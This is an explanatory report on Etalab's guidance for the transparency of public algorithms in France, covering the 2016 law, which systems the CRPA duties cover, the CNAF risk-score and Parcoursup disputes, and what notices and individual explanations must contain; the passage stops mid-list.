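# Etalab's guidance on public algorithms and their transparency in France

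## Etalab, the 2016 law and the guide to public algorithms

Since October 2016 French law has required public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use to make decisions about named people and organisations, such as how much tax a household owes, whether a teacher gets a transfer or which family gets a nursery place. The rules are in the code of relations between the public and the administration (CRPA). Etalab, the state's open-data team, wrote guidance to help administrations apply them. It published a guide to public algorithms in 2019, a practical sheet on notices to the people concerned in 2020, and another on inventories of algorithms in 2021. The guidance creates no duties of its own. Etalab uses it to explain which tools the law covers and what administrations must disclose, and to argue for doing somewhat more than the law requires.

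### Etalab and DINUM

Etalab, whose name combines the French words for "state" and "laboratory", began as a task force under the Prime Minister, in charge of open data, open government and the portal data.gouv.fr. It later became a department of DINUM, the interministerial digital directorate, which is also a service of the Prime Minister. In April 2026, DINUM's then director told deputies that the directorate had 250 staff and acted as the state's chief data officer (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). In an organisation note of January 2025, DINUM made Etalab responsible for opening up data, algorithms and source codes, and for the state's strategy on AI in public services. DINUM's organisation chart from the same month lists an interim head for the department.

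This arrangement ends on 1 January 2027, when an authority for AI and digital affairs called Ariane will succeed DINUM. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), its rules on AI in software development, gives that date, and the decree creating Ariane dates from 26 November 2026. According to *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026), an article from the IT consultancy SFEIR, Ariane's director will also be general administrator of data, algorithms and source codes, so a senior official will still have algorithms in their title. Ariane's main new power is to oblige ministries to use its shared digital tools. It is unclear whether Ariane will keep a department named Etalab.

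### What the guide means by an algorithm

Etalab starts from two definitions of an algorithm. The Larousse dictionary defines it as a set of operating rules that solves a stated problem in a finite number of operations, and that a programmer can translate into a computer program. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, defines it as a finite and unambiguous series of instructions that leads from input data to a result. Neither definition requires a computer, so Etalab concludes in *Les algorithmes publics*, the current text of the guide, that a scoring grid on paper can also be an algorithm.

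Etalab's broad definition of "algorithm" had a practical purpose. The sociologist Loup Cellard, who spent part of 2018 at Etalab for his doctorate, reports in *Theatres of algorithmic transparency* (2020) that civil servants seldom used the word, speaking instead of simulators, expert systems, grids of criteria or scoring. An office that associates "algorithm" with artificial intelligence will probably conclude that it has none, and Etalab's definition makes that conclusion hard to defend. But the definition also covers almost any rule-bound procedure, so only the legal test of coverage limits which procedures are included.

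Etalab sorts the algorithms it found in administrations by what they are for:

- Calculating an entitlement or an amount from rules fixed in advance, as in the income tax of 37 million households.
- Matching supply with demand, as when an administration allocates nursery places.
- Predicting a situation or a risk from data. Signaux Faibles, for instance, estimates which companies are in danger of failing.
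- Helping users decide. La Bonne Boîte, a service of the public employment agency, points jobseekers to firms where an unsolicited application may succeed.

The last use sits oddly with the others, since the administration decides nothing: the jobseeker does.

### Two disputes: income tax and university places

The first dispute began inside Etalab. In spring 2014 an intern there, a graduate student in economics, was working on OpenFisca, free software that simulates the French tax and benefit system. Rather than rewrite all the income-tax legislation as code, he asked the tax administration (DGFIP) for the program it already used. The official he needed worked one floor above him, and he briefly thought he might have the code within a week.

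Getting the code took about two years. The DGFIP official referred the matter upwards, and in November 2014 the intern applied to CADA, the commission that gives opinions when an administration refuses access to a document. CADA sided with him in under two months, reasoning that a citizen can obtain source code like any other administrative document. But CADA cannot compel anyone, and the DGFIP did not reply. In May 2015 he went to the Administrative Court of Paris, which agreed with CADA. The DGFIP released the code in April 2016. He had wanted code he could reuse, and nobody in the case had alleged that the calculation was unfair. Cellard points out that people recast the affair as one about "algorithms" only later.

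Admission Post-Bac (APB), the national system for university admissions, provoked more bitter complaints. About 850,000 school-leavers used it each year to apply to more than 10,000 courses, and they could enter almost no degree any other way. When a course had too many applicants, the system could select students by lottery. The lottery affected only 3,000 to 6,000 students, but it offended the French attachment to merit. Newspapers called APB a black box, and two student organisations went to the administrative courts.

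The professor behind APB blamed the regulations and the shortage of places rather than the algorithm. He argued that if 1,000 applicants put a course with 250 places first, there are few alternatives to a draw. He described the software's priority criteria as technical translations of political choices others had already made. He seems right about the draw, but his argument does not excuse the lack of information for families, which Cellard attributes to the ministry and the universities. In April 2017, Etalab reported on how to open up the system, and Parcoursup replaced APB in January 2018.

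Publishing the code could settle the tax dispute, but a student whom APB had turned down needed to know the selection rules and how the system had applied them to their own application.

### What the law of 2016 added

The Loi pour une République numérique, of 7 October 2016, provides for both remedies. It added source code to the list of administrative documents that people can obtain, confirming in statute what CADA had already held. Article 4 requires any individual decision based on an algorithm to carry a notice saying so, and requires the administration to disclose the rules and the main features of their application to anyone concerned who asks. Article 6 requires administrations to publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use in individual decisions. Parliament placed these duties in the CRPA, among the existing rules on access to documents, so the resulting "right to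 explanation" is, as Cellard describes it, a form of freedom of information.

He also credits the APB controversy with leading legislators to settle on the "algorithm" as the thing to regulate, but the idea is older. In September 2014 the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and the highest administrative court, recommended that anyone who bases decisions on an algorithm should have to disclose the personal data it uses and its general reasoning. The following month a deputy, Philippe Le Ray, asked the government how it would respond. *Question écrite n° 67501*, published by the Assemblée nationale, records the government's answer of December 2016, which presented articles 4 and 6 as following the recommendation for relations between the public and the administration. APB likely made the subject more urgent, but most of the press coverage that Cellard cites is from 2016 or later,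 after the Conseil d'État had made its proposal. The law is narrower than the recommendation, since these articles don't cover private decision-makers.

### From an open-government commitment to a guide

The new articles were difficult to understand even for people with legal training, and Etalab wanted the job of explaining them. In 2014, France had joined the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose members publish action plans every two years. Etalab's *Pour une action publique transparente et collaborative*, the French plan for 2018-2020, contains 21 commitments, and the sixth concerns the transparency of public algorithms and source codes. An Etalab adviser told Cellard that the team had written this commitment, which he called "a right to play", so that it could do the work.

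Under the sixth commitment, Etalab was to make recommendations to administrations on the essential information about their algorithms in the first half of 2018, and to complete five case studies by 2019, with civil society taking part. In October 2018 the team was still testing its explanations. The adviser and Cellard took a set of slides to the early-childhood department of a large city, partly to see whether a civil servant could follow their simplified version of the law, and partly to find out whether the allocation of nursery places counted as an "algorithm" under the law. Nursery places went into the guide as an example. data.europa.eu's *Enhancing transparency through open data* dates the guide to March 2019. If the guide is the set of recommendations promised in the plan, it was about nine months late.

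In June 2019 Etalab wrote an English white paper on keeping public-sector algorithms accountable for RightsCon in Tunis, a conference on human rights and technology. A workshop in March 2020 gathered comments on the first version of the guide, which Etalab then revised. It held a webinar on applying the duties in June 2020, and published the sheet on notices in October 2020 and the sheet on inventories in February 2021.

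The guide has changed little since then. *Expliquer les algorithmes publics* (2023), Etalab's PDF edition of the whole guidance, dated 2 March 2023, has essentially the same guide text as the current website. It still gives guides.etalab.gouv.fr as the address for the latest version, so the guidance probably moved to its present address, guides.data.gouv.fr, later. The web version has no revision date, but it still uses the future tense for a rule that took effect on 1 July 2020, and it calls the public employment agency Pôle Emploi, a name the agency dropped in January 2024. Etalab's *Guide sur les algorithmes publics à l'usage des administrations*, a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, had received no new material for over two years by April 2026. That is weaker evidence, because by 2023 Etalab kept the editable text in a different repository. On balance, the substance of the guide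 appears to date from 2020.

Lab IA, the state's AI laboratory, took shape at Etalab in the same period, but there is no basis for crediting it with the guide or the sheets, which bear Etalab's name and give its algorithms team as the contact. The plan covers Lab IA in a separate commitment, the eighth, whose calendar consists of ministries' AI roadmaps, a call for AI projects and the formation of the lab. The sixth commitment promises attention to machine learning, but as part of the work on public algorithms. The government decided on Lab IA in October 2018, and it started at the end of that year with the task of supporting administrations' own AI projects, according to DITP's *Développer l’utilisation des data-sciences et de l’intelligence artificielle pour une action publique*, a progress sheet from the directorate for public transformation. By 2024 the state had another body for developing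 AI, an incubator called ALLiaNCE, with which DINUM reported having developed eight products.

### Why administrations should answer for their algorithms

The law specifies what administrations must disclose, and Etalab also wanted to give them a reason to do so. It compared public algorithms with private ones, such as those Google uses to rank web pages, Facebook to order its news feed, and Uber to vary its fares with demand. Etalab argues that public algorithms differ because they exist to serve the general interest, they often execute the law, and users usually have no alternative to them. They are therefore forms of public action, and administrations must account for them as they do for anything else they do. The French term for this accountability is *redevabilité*. The idea already appears in article 15 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which entitles society to ask any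 public official for an account of his administration.

These premises are not equally strong. The idea that an algorithm should serve the general interest is an aspiration, and it does little to establish what anyone must disclose. The point about executing the law is stronger, because somebody has to turn the legal text into operations, and a citizen who reads only the statute cannot check how they did it. The lack of alternatives explains why this matters so much to the person affected. A passenger who dislikes Uber's fares can take a taxi, but an APB applicant had no alternative. This premise fails, however, for some of Etalab's own examples, such as La Bonne Boîte, which jobseekers are free to ignore. The argument is strongest for algorithms that calculate entitlements or allocate places.

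Etalab places responsibility on the administrations that use algorithms more than on the algorithms themselves. This was a useful correction after APB, when critics had been quick to blame the software for a policy.

An administration should do six things: signal, describe, justify, explain effects, give access and allow challenge. Etalab notes that several of these correspond to legal duties, and gives the first four as examples, but it does not separate law from advice within each one. The table separates them for algorithms used in individual decisions, by comparing the list with the duties Etalab describes in the guide and the 2018-2020 plan.

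| What the administration should do | What the law requires | What Etalab adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that it uses an algorithm | An explicit notice to the person concerned | Nothing further for these algorithms |
| Describe how the algorithm works | Online publication of the rules of the main algorithms, except by small bodies | A general description of the others |
| Justify its use | A statement of the algorithm's purposes, in the notice | The reasons for using an algorithm at all |
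| Explain its effects | An account of one person's case, on request | The wider effects, on particular groups and in general |
| Give access | Source code, as an administrative document | Documentation to go with the code |
| Allow challenge | Under data-protection law, information that lets a person contest the logic of an automated decision | A statement of the available routes of appeal, which the CRPA's algorithm duties do not include |

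If an algorithm does not lead to an individual decision, the CRPA duties do not apply and most of the list is only advice, although the rules on source code and personal data may still apply.

Etalab wants administrations to answer both to the individuals concerned and to society as a whole, but the legal duties serve individuals far better. Someone who has received a decision can demand an explanation of it. A journalist or local association that wants to know why a city chose to score applicants, or which neighbourhoods the scoring disadvantages, is asking for information that Etalab only recommends providing.

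Cellard is more sceptical about the whole effort. He followed the first use of the new right to explanation, a journalist's request about the housing tax. Once Etalab and the DGFIP realised that they could not fully account for the algorithm, they negotiated the limits of what to make public, then presented the disclosure as exemplary. He concludes that this kind of transparency had become detached from accountability. His evidence is a single case from 2018, before the guide existed, and the DGFIP did disclose something. But the case reveals a weakness in the six-part list, because an administration can skip the recommended items without breaking any rule and still call itself transparent. Etalab proposes that each administration start by listing the algorithms that the rules may cover and publishing the list where people can find it, a step that outsiders can easily check.

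## Which algorithms the transparency rules cover

To draw up such a list, an office has to know which of its tools count. Etalab condenses the CRPA's provisions into four conditions, and the duties apply only to a system that meets all of them:

- The user is a state administration, a local authority, or another public or private body with a public-service mission.
- The system is an algorithm.
- The body makes individual administrative decisions with the system's help.
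- None of the secrets protected by article L.311-5, 2° of the CRPA applies.

### The four conditions

The condition about the user depends on the user's task, not its legal status, so a private association that runs a public service has the same duties as a ministry.

The next condition is that the administration uses "algorithmic processing", which for Etalab includes an Excel workbook or a scoring grid on paper. An office that marks grant applications by hand against fixed criteria therefore meets it. The CRPA does not define the term, so a court could exclude the paper grid, though it seems very unlikely to exclude the workbook.

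Etalab takes its definition of an individual administrative decision from a 1997 government circular: a decision that an administrative authority makes and addresses to one or more named persons. A named person can also be a company, an association or another public body. A city's scale of school-canteen charges is a general rule, but applying it to a particular family produces an individual decision.

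The transparency rules cover both fully automated decisions and decisions that people make with the help of an algorithm. Etalab gave an example of each in slides for its June 2020 webinar. The public employment agency uses a fully automated process to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefit, based on a set of criteria. A city uses a decision-support tool when it scores nursery applications on household composition, income and disability, then leaves the choice to a committee chaired by an elected official.

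Etalab's phrase "with the help of" an algorithm is slightly broader than the statute's "on the basis of". But the implementing rules support Etalab's reading. They entitle a person who asks to learn how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which would be pointless if the rules covered only decisions that the algorithm made alone. Neither wording sets a minimum contribution, which makes some of the cases below hard to decide.

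Article L.311-5 protects documents whose disclosure would harm certain interests, including the secrecy of government deliberations, national defence, foreign policy, state and public security, the security of people and information systems, and the investigation and prevention of offences. An office therefore cannot justify secrecy solely on the grounds that it works on security or fraud.

Secrecy also has wider consequences than the absence of a decision, because a protected secret defeats a request for the source code too.

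### Eight cases from the guide

Etalab's guide ends with a quiz on eight real systems, six of which fall under the rules. The guide explains its answer for only three: La Bonne Boîte, the tax-fraud system and the emergency calls. For the others, the table gives the condition that seems to matter most.

| System | Do the duties apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Education ministry: transfers of primary-school teachers | Yes | A decision about a named public employee counts |
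| Lozère département: allowance for dependent elderly people | Yes | The département decides on a named person's entitlement |
| La Bonne Boîte: firms likely to recruit | No | The administration makes no decision |
| Interior ministry: the main state grant to local authorities | Yes | The recipient can be a public body |
| Social landlord: ranking of housing applications | Yes | Decision support counts, although a committee allocates the homes |
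| Tax administration: targeting of fraud checks (CFVR) | No | A protected secret applies |
| SOS Médecins Grand Paris: sorting of calls by urgency | Yes | The service has a public-service mission, and sorting counts as a decision |
| Pays de la Loire prefecture: nursery places for civil servants | Yes | Ranking the requests helps to decide them |

La Bonne Boîte's exemption depends on how the employment agency uses the tool's predictions. Even with the code unchanged, the exemption would end if an adviser relied on those predictions to refuse someone a training course, because the agency would then be making an individual decision with the algorithm's help.

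CFVR (*ciblage de la fraude et valorisation des requêtes*) helps the tax administration choose whom to check for fraud. Etalab exempts it under the secrecy that protects the investigation and prevention of offences, so by its reading the tax administration does not have to give an audited taxpayer any notice that an algorithm was used. Taxpayers who know what triggers a check can avoid triggering it, which is a good reason to withhold the selection criteria. It does not justify hiding the fact that an algorithm took part, especially since the existence of CFVR is already public through a ministerial order of August 2017, which Etalab cites as its source for the system.

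Etalab considers that SOS Médecins, which sends doctors to patients' homes, has a public-service mission, though this could be questioned. It also treats ranking emergency calls in a queue as a "decision", even though nobody sends the caller a formal ruling. For this it relies on an opinion from CADA, which considered similar sorting by the Paris fire brigade and the SAMU, the public emergency medical service, to be an individual administrative decision.

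CADA's conclusion makes sense from the caller's point of view, since a place in the queue may matter more to them than most official letters. But it stretches the ordinary idea of a decision a long way. With nursery places, the ranking leads to a formal act by a committee, whereas with an emergency call the ranking itself largely determines what happens next. If such a ranking counts as a decision, many other systems that sort people could come under the rules, though a court might not go so far.

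### CNAF's risk score

CNAF, the national family-benefits agency, gives claimants' files a risk score and uses it to select households for checks. CNAF (2026) describes the current model as a decision-support algorithm that helps its controllers find the files most likely to contain large overpayments. Checks can also begin when CNAF's information system or a member of staff detects an anomaly, or when a partner organisation reports one.

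The technique is old and fairly simple. At a hearing in March 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), Soizic Pénicaud told deputies that the score rests on a logistic regression. Pénicaud, who used to work at DINUM, co-founded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics (ODAP), a volunteer association. In its general form, a logistic regression estimates the probability *p* of an outcome, here a large overpayment, from a person's characteristics *x*:

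ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

Each coefficient β measures how much a characteristic raises or lowers the score. Statisticians often report its exponential, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.5, other things being equal, and a ratio below 1 means that the characteristic reduces those odds.

The version in use since January 2026 covers two years of data and combines two such models. One scores the months for which CNAF used its monthly income-data system, and the other scores the remaining months. A final program weights the two results.

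The argument against treating selection for a check as a decision is that opening a check changes nobody's entitlement. If the controller then finds an overpayment and CNAF reclaims it, CNAF has made an individual decision, but based on the controller's findings rather than on the selection. French administrative law tends to treat the steps leading up to a decision as preparatory.

The argument in favour is that the score largely determines who is checked. According to the November 2025 minutes of CNAF's AI ethics committee, quoted in the *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief from the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, controllers see files in descending order of score and check almost all of the top 1%. CNAF carried out 254,158 checks of this kind in 2021, reaching about 1.9% of its 13.66 million claimant households. For a household at the top of the list, the controller's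 discretion seems to make little difference.

CADA's reasoning on emergency calls supports the same conclusion. The quiz supports it more weakly, because Etalab could have exempted CFVR on the ground that choosing whom to check is not a decision, but relied on secrecy instead. By the guide's logic, CNAF's selection therefore probably meets the third condition, though a court that applied the traditional notion of an administrative decision could easily disagree.

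La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations applied to the Conseil d'État on 15 October 2024 to challenge the CNAF director's refusal to withdraw the system; his silence counted legally as a refusal. Their argument about decisions relies on article 22 of the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not rely on the CRPA's transparency duties.

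The main precedent is *SCHUFA Holding*, a December 2023 judgment about a German credit-scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's probability of repaying could itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF replies that its controllers have no direct access to the scores, and that only an administrative act can be a decision. The claimants answer that an ordered list has the same effect as a visible score, and that "decision" in the GDPR is a concept of EU law, so French legal categories cannot narrow it. They add that if the score had no significant effect on who is checked, CNAF could not show that it needed to process the data.

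The claimants seem right that the score has a strong influence. They will probably find it harder to show that the processing is *solely* automated for files further down the list, where controllers appear to have more choice. Even a clear win on article 22 would not settle whether the CRPA's duties apply, because the CRPA uses the French notion of a decision, the one CNAF is defending.

The claimants also allege discrimination. They cite an internal CNAF study in which recipients of several benefits, including the minimum income and the allowance for disabled children, were over-represented among the top 5% of scores. They say CNAF disputes the study's reliability but accepts that its targeting tends by design to affect low-income households more than better-off ones.

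**Does fraud control make the score secret?** CNAF long refused to release the code it was using. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that CNAF published the new model on 15 January 2026, including the programs that contain the coefficients. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's brief, CNAF filed a defence that still argued for keeping the current code secret, without mentioning the publication. The association then asked for the preceding model, which CNAF was using when it made the contested decision, and was still waiting for an answer when it filed its brief.

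The relevant secrecy rule concerns offences, but CNAF says it is targeting overpayments, many of which result from honest mistakes. This weakens the comparison with CFVR, but the comparison still has some force because CNAF presented the new model in an April 2026 press kit on checks and fraud.

The risk of evasion is real but limited. CNAF has argued in court that its criteria are facts it needs anyway to calculate benefits. Claimants therefore already have to declare them, and someone who changes an answer to lower their score may also lose money or commit a new fraud. But CNAF has also told the court that the model targets households with no income less than other households, which could help someone thinking of hiding their earnings. CNAF has now published the coefficients of a model in active use, so it presumably considers this risk tolerable. A blanket refusal for an older model is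 therefore much harder to defend.

Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, and the coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026, according to its press release, La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*. The latest public document in the case appears to be the claimants' brief of February 2026. There is no sign of a ruling as of early December, and it is unclear whether the hearing took place.

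### Parcoursup: local rankings and national code

People often confuse two disputes over Parcoursup. One is about how each university ranks its applicants, and the other is about the software of the national platform that collects applications and makes offers.

**Local rankings.** Teaching staff examine the applications to their course, and many use a spreadsheet or similar tool to produce a first ranking from marks and other criteria. This practice clearly meets the guide's four conditions, because a public university is making decisions about named applicants with an algorithm's help, and Etalab's list of secrets does not mention the deliberations of teaching staff. But Parliament added a separate exemption to the Education Code in March 2018, when it gave Parcoursup its legal basis. To keep those deliberations confidential, the code considers a university's algorithm duties met if it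 tells applicants that they can ask for the criteria and the reasons for the decision on their own application.

The student union UNEF tested the exemption by asking the Université des Antilles for its ranking algorithm. An administrative court ordered disclosure, but in June 2019 the Conseil d'État overturned the order. It held that under the Education Code only applicants can obtain this information, and only about their own case.

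UNEF then challenged the exemption. In decision 2020-834 QPC of April 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel derived a constitutional right of access to administrative documents from article 15 of the Declaration of 1789, the same article that Etalab cites for accountability. It upheld the exemption on the condition that, after each year's admissions, every institution publish the criteria it used to examine applications and state how far it used an algorithm to do so.

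This compromise seems reasonable. Staff may need privacy to discuss individual applicants frankly, but that reason does not extend to a formula they apply to everyone. Outsiders still get less than they would under the ordinary rules, since an institution can publish its criteria without their exact weights. An administration that meets all four conditions may also benefit from an exemption in another code. Etalab's guide omits this one, even though it uses Parcoursup as an example of matching.

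The higher-education ministry published the code of the national platform's central matching procedure in 2018, so the later dispute presumably concerns the rest of the software. At the March 2026 hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe said that CADA had favoured publication, the administration had refused, and a court had accepted the refusal because security flaws created a risk. The protected secret here is the security of information systems. An attacker who could read the code might find a weakness and interfere with the allocation of university places, which could do serious damage.

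Latombe asked Pénicaud how to balance that risk against transparency. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Pénicaud replied that the British government, which keeps a central inventory of public algorithms, thinks it better to fix flaws in source code than to refuse publication.

The reply is persuasive as a general policy, because a flaw is dangerous whether or not the code is public, and an administration that knows about one ought to fix it. It is less persuasive as an answer to the court, which had to consider the software as it stood. Repairs to a large system take time, and publishing the code before they are finished could expose applicants' data. The security argument therefore justifies delaying publication or removing sensitive passages better than it justifies permanent secrecy. It is also no reason to withhold a plain description of the rules, which is far less useful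 to an attacker.

### Assistants and transcription tools

All these disputes concern systems that score, rank or match people. Administrations now also use generative AI to summarise files, transcribe interviews and draft text. The four conditions fit these tools badly because transcripts and summaries are not decisions, even if an official reads a summary just before making one.

Pénicaud raised this problem with the deputies. According to the Assemblée nationale record, administrations regard such tools as harmless because they take over repetitive tasks and a human checks the output. Pénicaud's French example was Parole, which the police use to transcribe interviews with child victims. An official must reread the transcripts. Parole would probably fall outside the CRPA's duties anyway, because a criminal investigation does not lead to an administrative decision. Pénicaud's British example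 is more relevant. A study of tools that summarise social care interviews found that they played down women's health problems. If a council relies on such a summary to decide how much help someone receives, the bias can affect the decision even though the tool made no recommendation.

Etalab's phrase "with the help of" is broad enough to cover that council's French equivalent, but the statutory "on the basis of" probably is not. Stretching the rules to cover it would also be difficult in practice, because a person who asks for an individual explanation is entitled to the algorithm's parameters and their weighting, as applied to their own situation. CNAF can extract these from a logistic regression, but an office using a commercial language model could hardly provide anything comparable.

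ODAP avoids the problem by defining a public algorithm as any system that automates actions or the production of results, even partly. That definition suits an association that wants to know what the state is using, but it would be too broad as a legal test because it would require a notice on every letter an official had spell-checked. A narrower rule might cover tools that select or reword the facts on which an official decides. Human review offers the least protection with such tools, because an official who reads only a summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

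## What people must be told about an algorithmic decision

An administration whose algorithm meets the four conditions must publish the rules of its main algorithms online, put an explicit notice on each decision, and give an individual explanation to anyone concerned who asks. Small administrations are exempt from online publication but must still provide the notice and the explanation. In practice the explanation depends on the notice, because people rarely ask about an algorithm they have never heard of.

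### The explicit notice

The notice must appear online and on the document that informs the person of the decision, such as a tax bill or a letter of refusal, and it has to be visible. Etalab takes its contents from article R.311-3-1-1 of the CRPA:

- the administration responsible for the decision;
- the purpose of the algorithm;
- a reminder that the person has a right to obtain the algorithm's rules and the main features of how the administration applied them;
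- how to exercise that right.

Etalab also offers model wording with three blanks to fill in: the purpose, a link to the published rules and a contact. The wording says that the administration took the decision on the basis of algorithmic processing, and that the person can ask for the rules and for how they were applied in their case. If the administration has not replied one month after receiving the request, the person has two months to take the matter to CADA.

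The model comes largely from *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019), a report that Etalab commissioned from students at ENA, then the state's school for senior civil servants. Several administrations had told the students that a standard text would help. The students' draft offered people the "main characteristics" of the algorithm's implementation, a phrase close to the regulation's wording. Etalab improved the draft by replacing this with a reference to the person's own case.

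The wording still has gaps. It covers an administration's silence but not an outright refusal, although CADA deals with both. More seriously, the opening sentence is the same whether the algorithm made the decision alone or only helped an official, so the reader has to make a request to find out which. An administration could easily add that information to the notice.

### The individual explanation

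Under article R.311-3-1-2, a person who asks is entitled to four items, in an intelligible form and as far as protected secrets allow:

1. the degree to which the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
2. the data it processed and their sources;
3. its parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations it performed.

The ENA students worked out what these might mean in practice. For a decision-support tool, the first item should cover when a human steps in, and whether that human has discretion or only checks the result for accuracy. The second should separate what the person affected by the decision declared from what came from the administration's own files or from third parties such as employers. The students recommended answering the last two together, since they are closely linked. For a benefit, that means setting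 out the factors in the calculation, and for scarce places, listing each criterion and its points.

They also proposed a useful test of whether the person can check that the result follows from the rules and their own data. A general description of the system would fail this test, and so would the source code for most people. The test is realistic, at least for a points system. The students reported that Paris already published its criteria for social housing, with the points for each, and let applicants check their own score.

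### Example: a refused nursery place

Etalab's webinar used the example of a town that scores nursery applications before a committee decides. In an invented case, such a town has 180 applications for 60 places.

The town gives a single parent 30 points and a couple 10, plus 5 for each other dependent child. A monthly household income below €2,000 earns 30 points, one between €2,000 and €4,000 earns 20, and a higher one earns 10. A disability in the household adds 25 points, and each month of waiting adds 1, up to 12. A couple with one other child applies and receives a refusal. The letter carries this notice, adapted from Etalab's model:

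> The town based this decision on algorithmic processing, which ranks applications for nursery places by priority. The rules are on the town's website. Under articles R.311-3-1-1 and R.311-3-1-2 of the CRPA, you can ask the early-childhood department for these rules and for an account of how we applied them to you. If we have not replied one month after receiving your request, you have two months from then to apply to CADA, following the instructions on its website.

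The couple asks, and the town replies:

| Item | The town's answer (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Degree and mode of contribution | The grid ranked all 180 applications. The committee then examined them. It followed the ranking for 58 places and gave the other two to families in urgent need. |
| Data and sources | Household and disability: your application form. Income of €3,200 a month: your last tax return. Waiting time: our register. |
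| Parameters and weights, applied to your case | Couple: 10. One other child: 5. Income between €2,000 and €4,000: 20. No disability: 0. Seven months' wait: 7. |
| Operations performed | 10 + 5 + 20 + 0 + 7 = 42 points. We ranked applications by total score. Yours came 71st, and the 58th had 46 points. |

Suppose that one parent has lost their job since that tax return, and the household now lives on €1,800 a month. The couple can see from the second item that the town used an out-of-date income. The current figure would give them 30 points for income and a total of 52, which is above 46. They could not have learned this from the refusal or the published grid. The town might answer that its rules specify last year's income, but the argument would then be about whether that rule is sensible.

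The four items do not clearly include the cut-off, which is the score of the 58th application. Without it, the couple could not tell whether ten more points would have changed the decision. A town that wants its explanation to be useful should probably give the cut-off, which reveals very little about any other family.

### The stricter rule for fully automated decisions

If the town had left out the notice, it would have broken the law, but the refusal would not automatically have been void, because that rule applies only to fully automated decisions.

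For forty years the data-protection law of 6 January 1978 prohibited public bodies from making individual decisions by computer alone. The CNIL relied on that ban when it issued a formal notice against APB, the old university admissions system. Less than a year later the ban had gone. The GDPR let member states authorise such decisions, and France did so in a law of 20 June 2018, subject to safeguards. These are listed in the Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the independent authority (in French, the Défenseur des droits) that protects users of public services:

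- The administration must inform the person that it used an algorithm.
- It must keep control of the algorithm.
- It may not use sensitive data, such as health data.
- A human must look at the case if the person appeals to the administration.

Under Article 47 of the 1978 law, since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without the explicit notice is void. The administration must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed their case.

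A court that annuls a benefit refusal because it lacked a notice does not award the benefit, and the administration can usually take the same decision again with the notice attached. Nullity is a more serious threat to an agency that makes millions of similar decisions, since one missing sentence could expose all of them to challenge.

Etalab's guide presents nullity as applying to every fully automated process, which seems too broad because article 47 concerns the processing of personal data. A company or local authority that receives a fully automated decision is entitled to a notice under the CRPA, but it probably cannot have the decision annulled under article 47 if the notice is missing.

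A missing notice may not be enough to annul a decision made with a decision-support tool. Under the Conseil d'État's *Danthony* judgment of 2011, a procedural defect makes a decision illegal only if it deprived the person of a guarantee or could have influenced the outcome. The omission can hardly have influenced a decision the committee had already made. The couple in the example would therefore have to persuade a court that the notice is a guarantee.

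Whether the nullity rule applies therefore depends on whether a human really took part in the decision. The Defender of Rights argues that a decision is fully automated if the official always presses "confirm" without checking anything. One complaint concerned Affelnet, the system that helps allocate places in upper secondary schools. In 2021 it rejected all of a pupil's choices after someone recorded her school assessments as 0.000. A committee was supposed to assist with these decisions, but nobody queried the figure, and the education authority did not tell the Defender what the committee had done. The Defender concluded that the decision was entirely automated. By that reasoning, an agency cannot avoid the nullity rule just by describing its software as decision support.

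Reclassification could also trigger the ban on sensitive data. A nursery grid that awards points for disability might be lawful only if the committee is active. The Defender notes, however, that French case law tends not to treat the mere fact of a disability as health data.

### Machine learning that nobody can explain

Etalab infers from the duty to explain in detail that if an administration cannot explain a machine learning system, it may use the system only for decision support, with a human in the loop. The implied ban on letting such systems decide without a human has much better support than the permission to use them for decision support.

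The duty seems to have had this purpose from the start. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed almost the same wording as the current article 47. Its stated aim was to stop administrations from automating individual decisions with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, and it gave deep learning as an example.

Bruno Retailleau and other parliamentarians then challenged the bill before the Conseil constitutionnel. Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provisions on automated decisions but interpreted them strictly. The administration must be able to explain what the algorithm did, so it may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation.

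This does not rule out machine learning. Many models learn from past data once and then apply fixed rules until someone retrains them. A logistic regression like CNAF's risk score could satisfy the Conseil if the agency validated each new version. A large neural network can also have fixed rules once trained, but an agency would struggle to explain its results in detail. Etalab's test of whether the agency can explain the model therefore fits the legislation better than a test of whether the model keeps learning.

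The permission is more doubtful, because the Conseil was ruling on fully automated decisions and its reasoning does not establish that there are no limits once an official is involved. The four items also apply to decision support, and the regulation makes an exception for protected secrets but not for models that are too complicated. The Defender of Rights therefore thinks the Conseil's limit can probably be extended to partly automated decisions. The report cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who thinks current techniques can only approximate the weight a model gives to each feature.

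An approximate explanation might be enough, since the regulation requires weights only "where applicable". But an agency that could not explain at all how its model had treated a particular person would be in breach, whether or not a human took part in the decision. On balance, Etalab correctly identifies what the law prohibits but is too lenient about what it allows. The Defender of Rights has asked the government to determine which systems administrations may use for decision support, which suggests that the question was still open in 2024.

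### Compliance since 2019

No one seems to have counted how many decisions carry a notice or how many people have asked for an explanation. The evidence consists of interviews, complaints and one parliamentary question.

In June 2019, more than two and a half years after the law, the ENA students found that administrations were adopting the rules slowly and unevenly, and that very few people had made requests. The administrations gave several reasons:

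- They lacked the staff and money.
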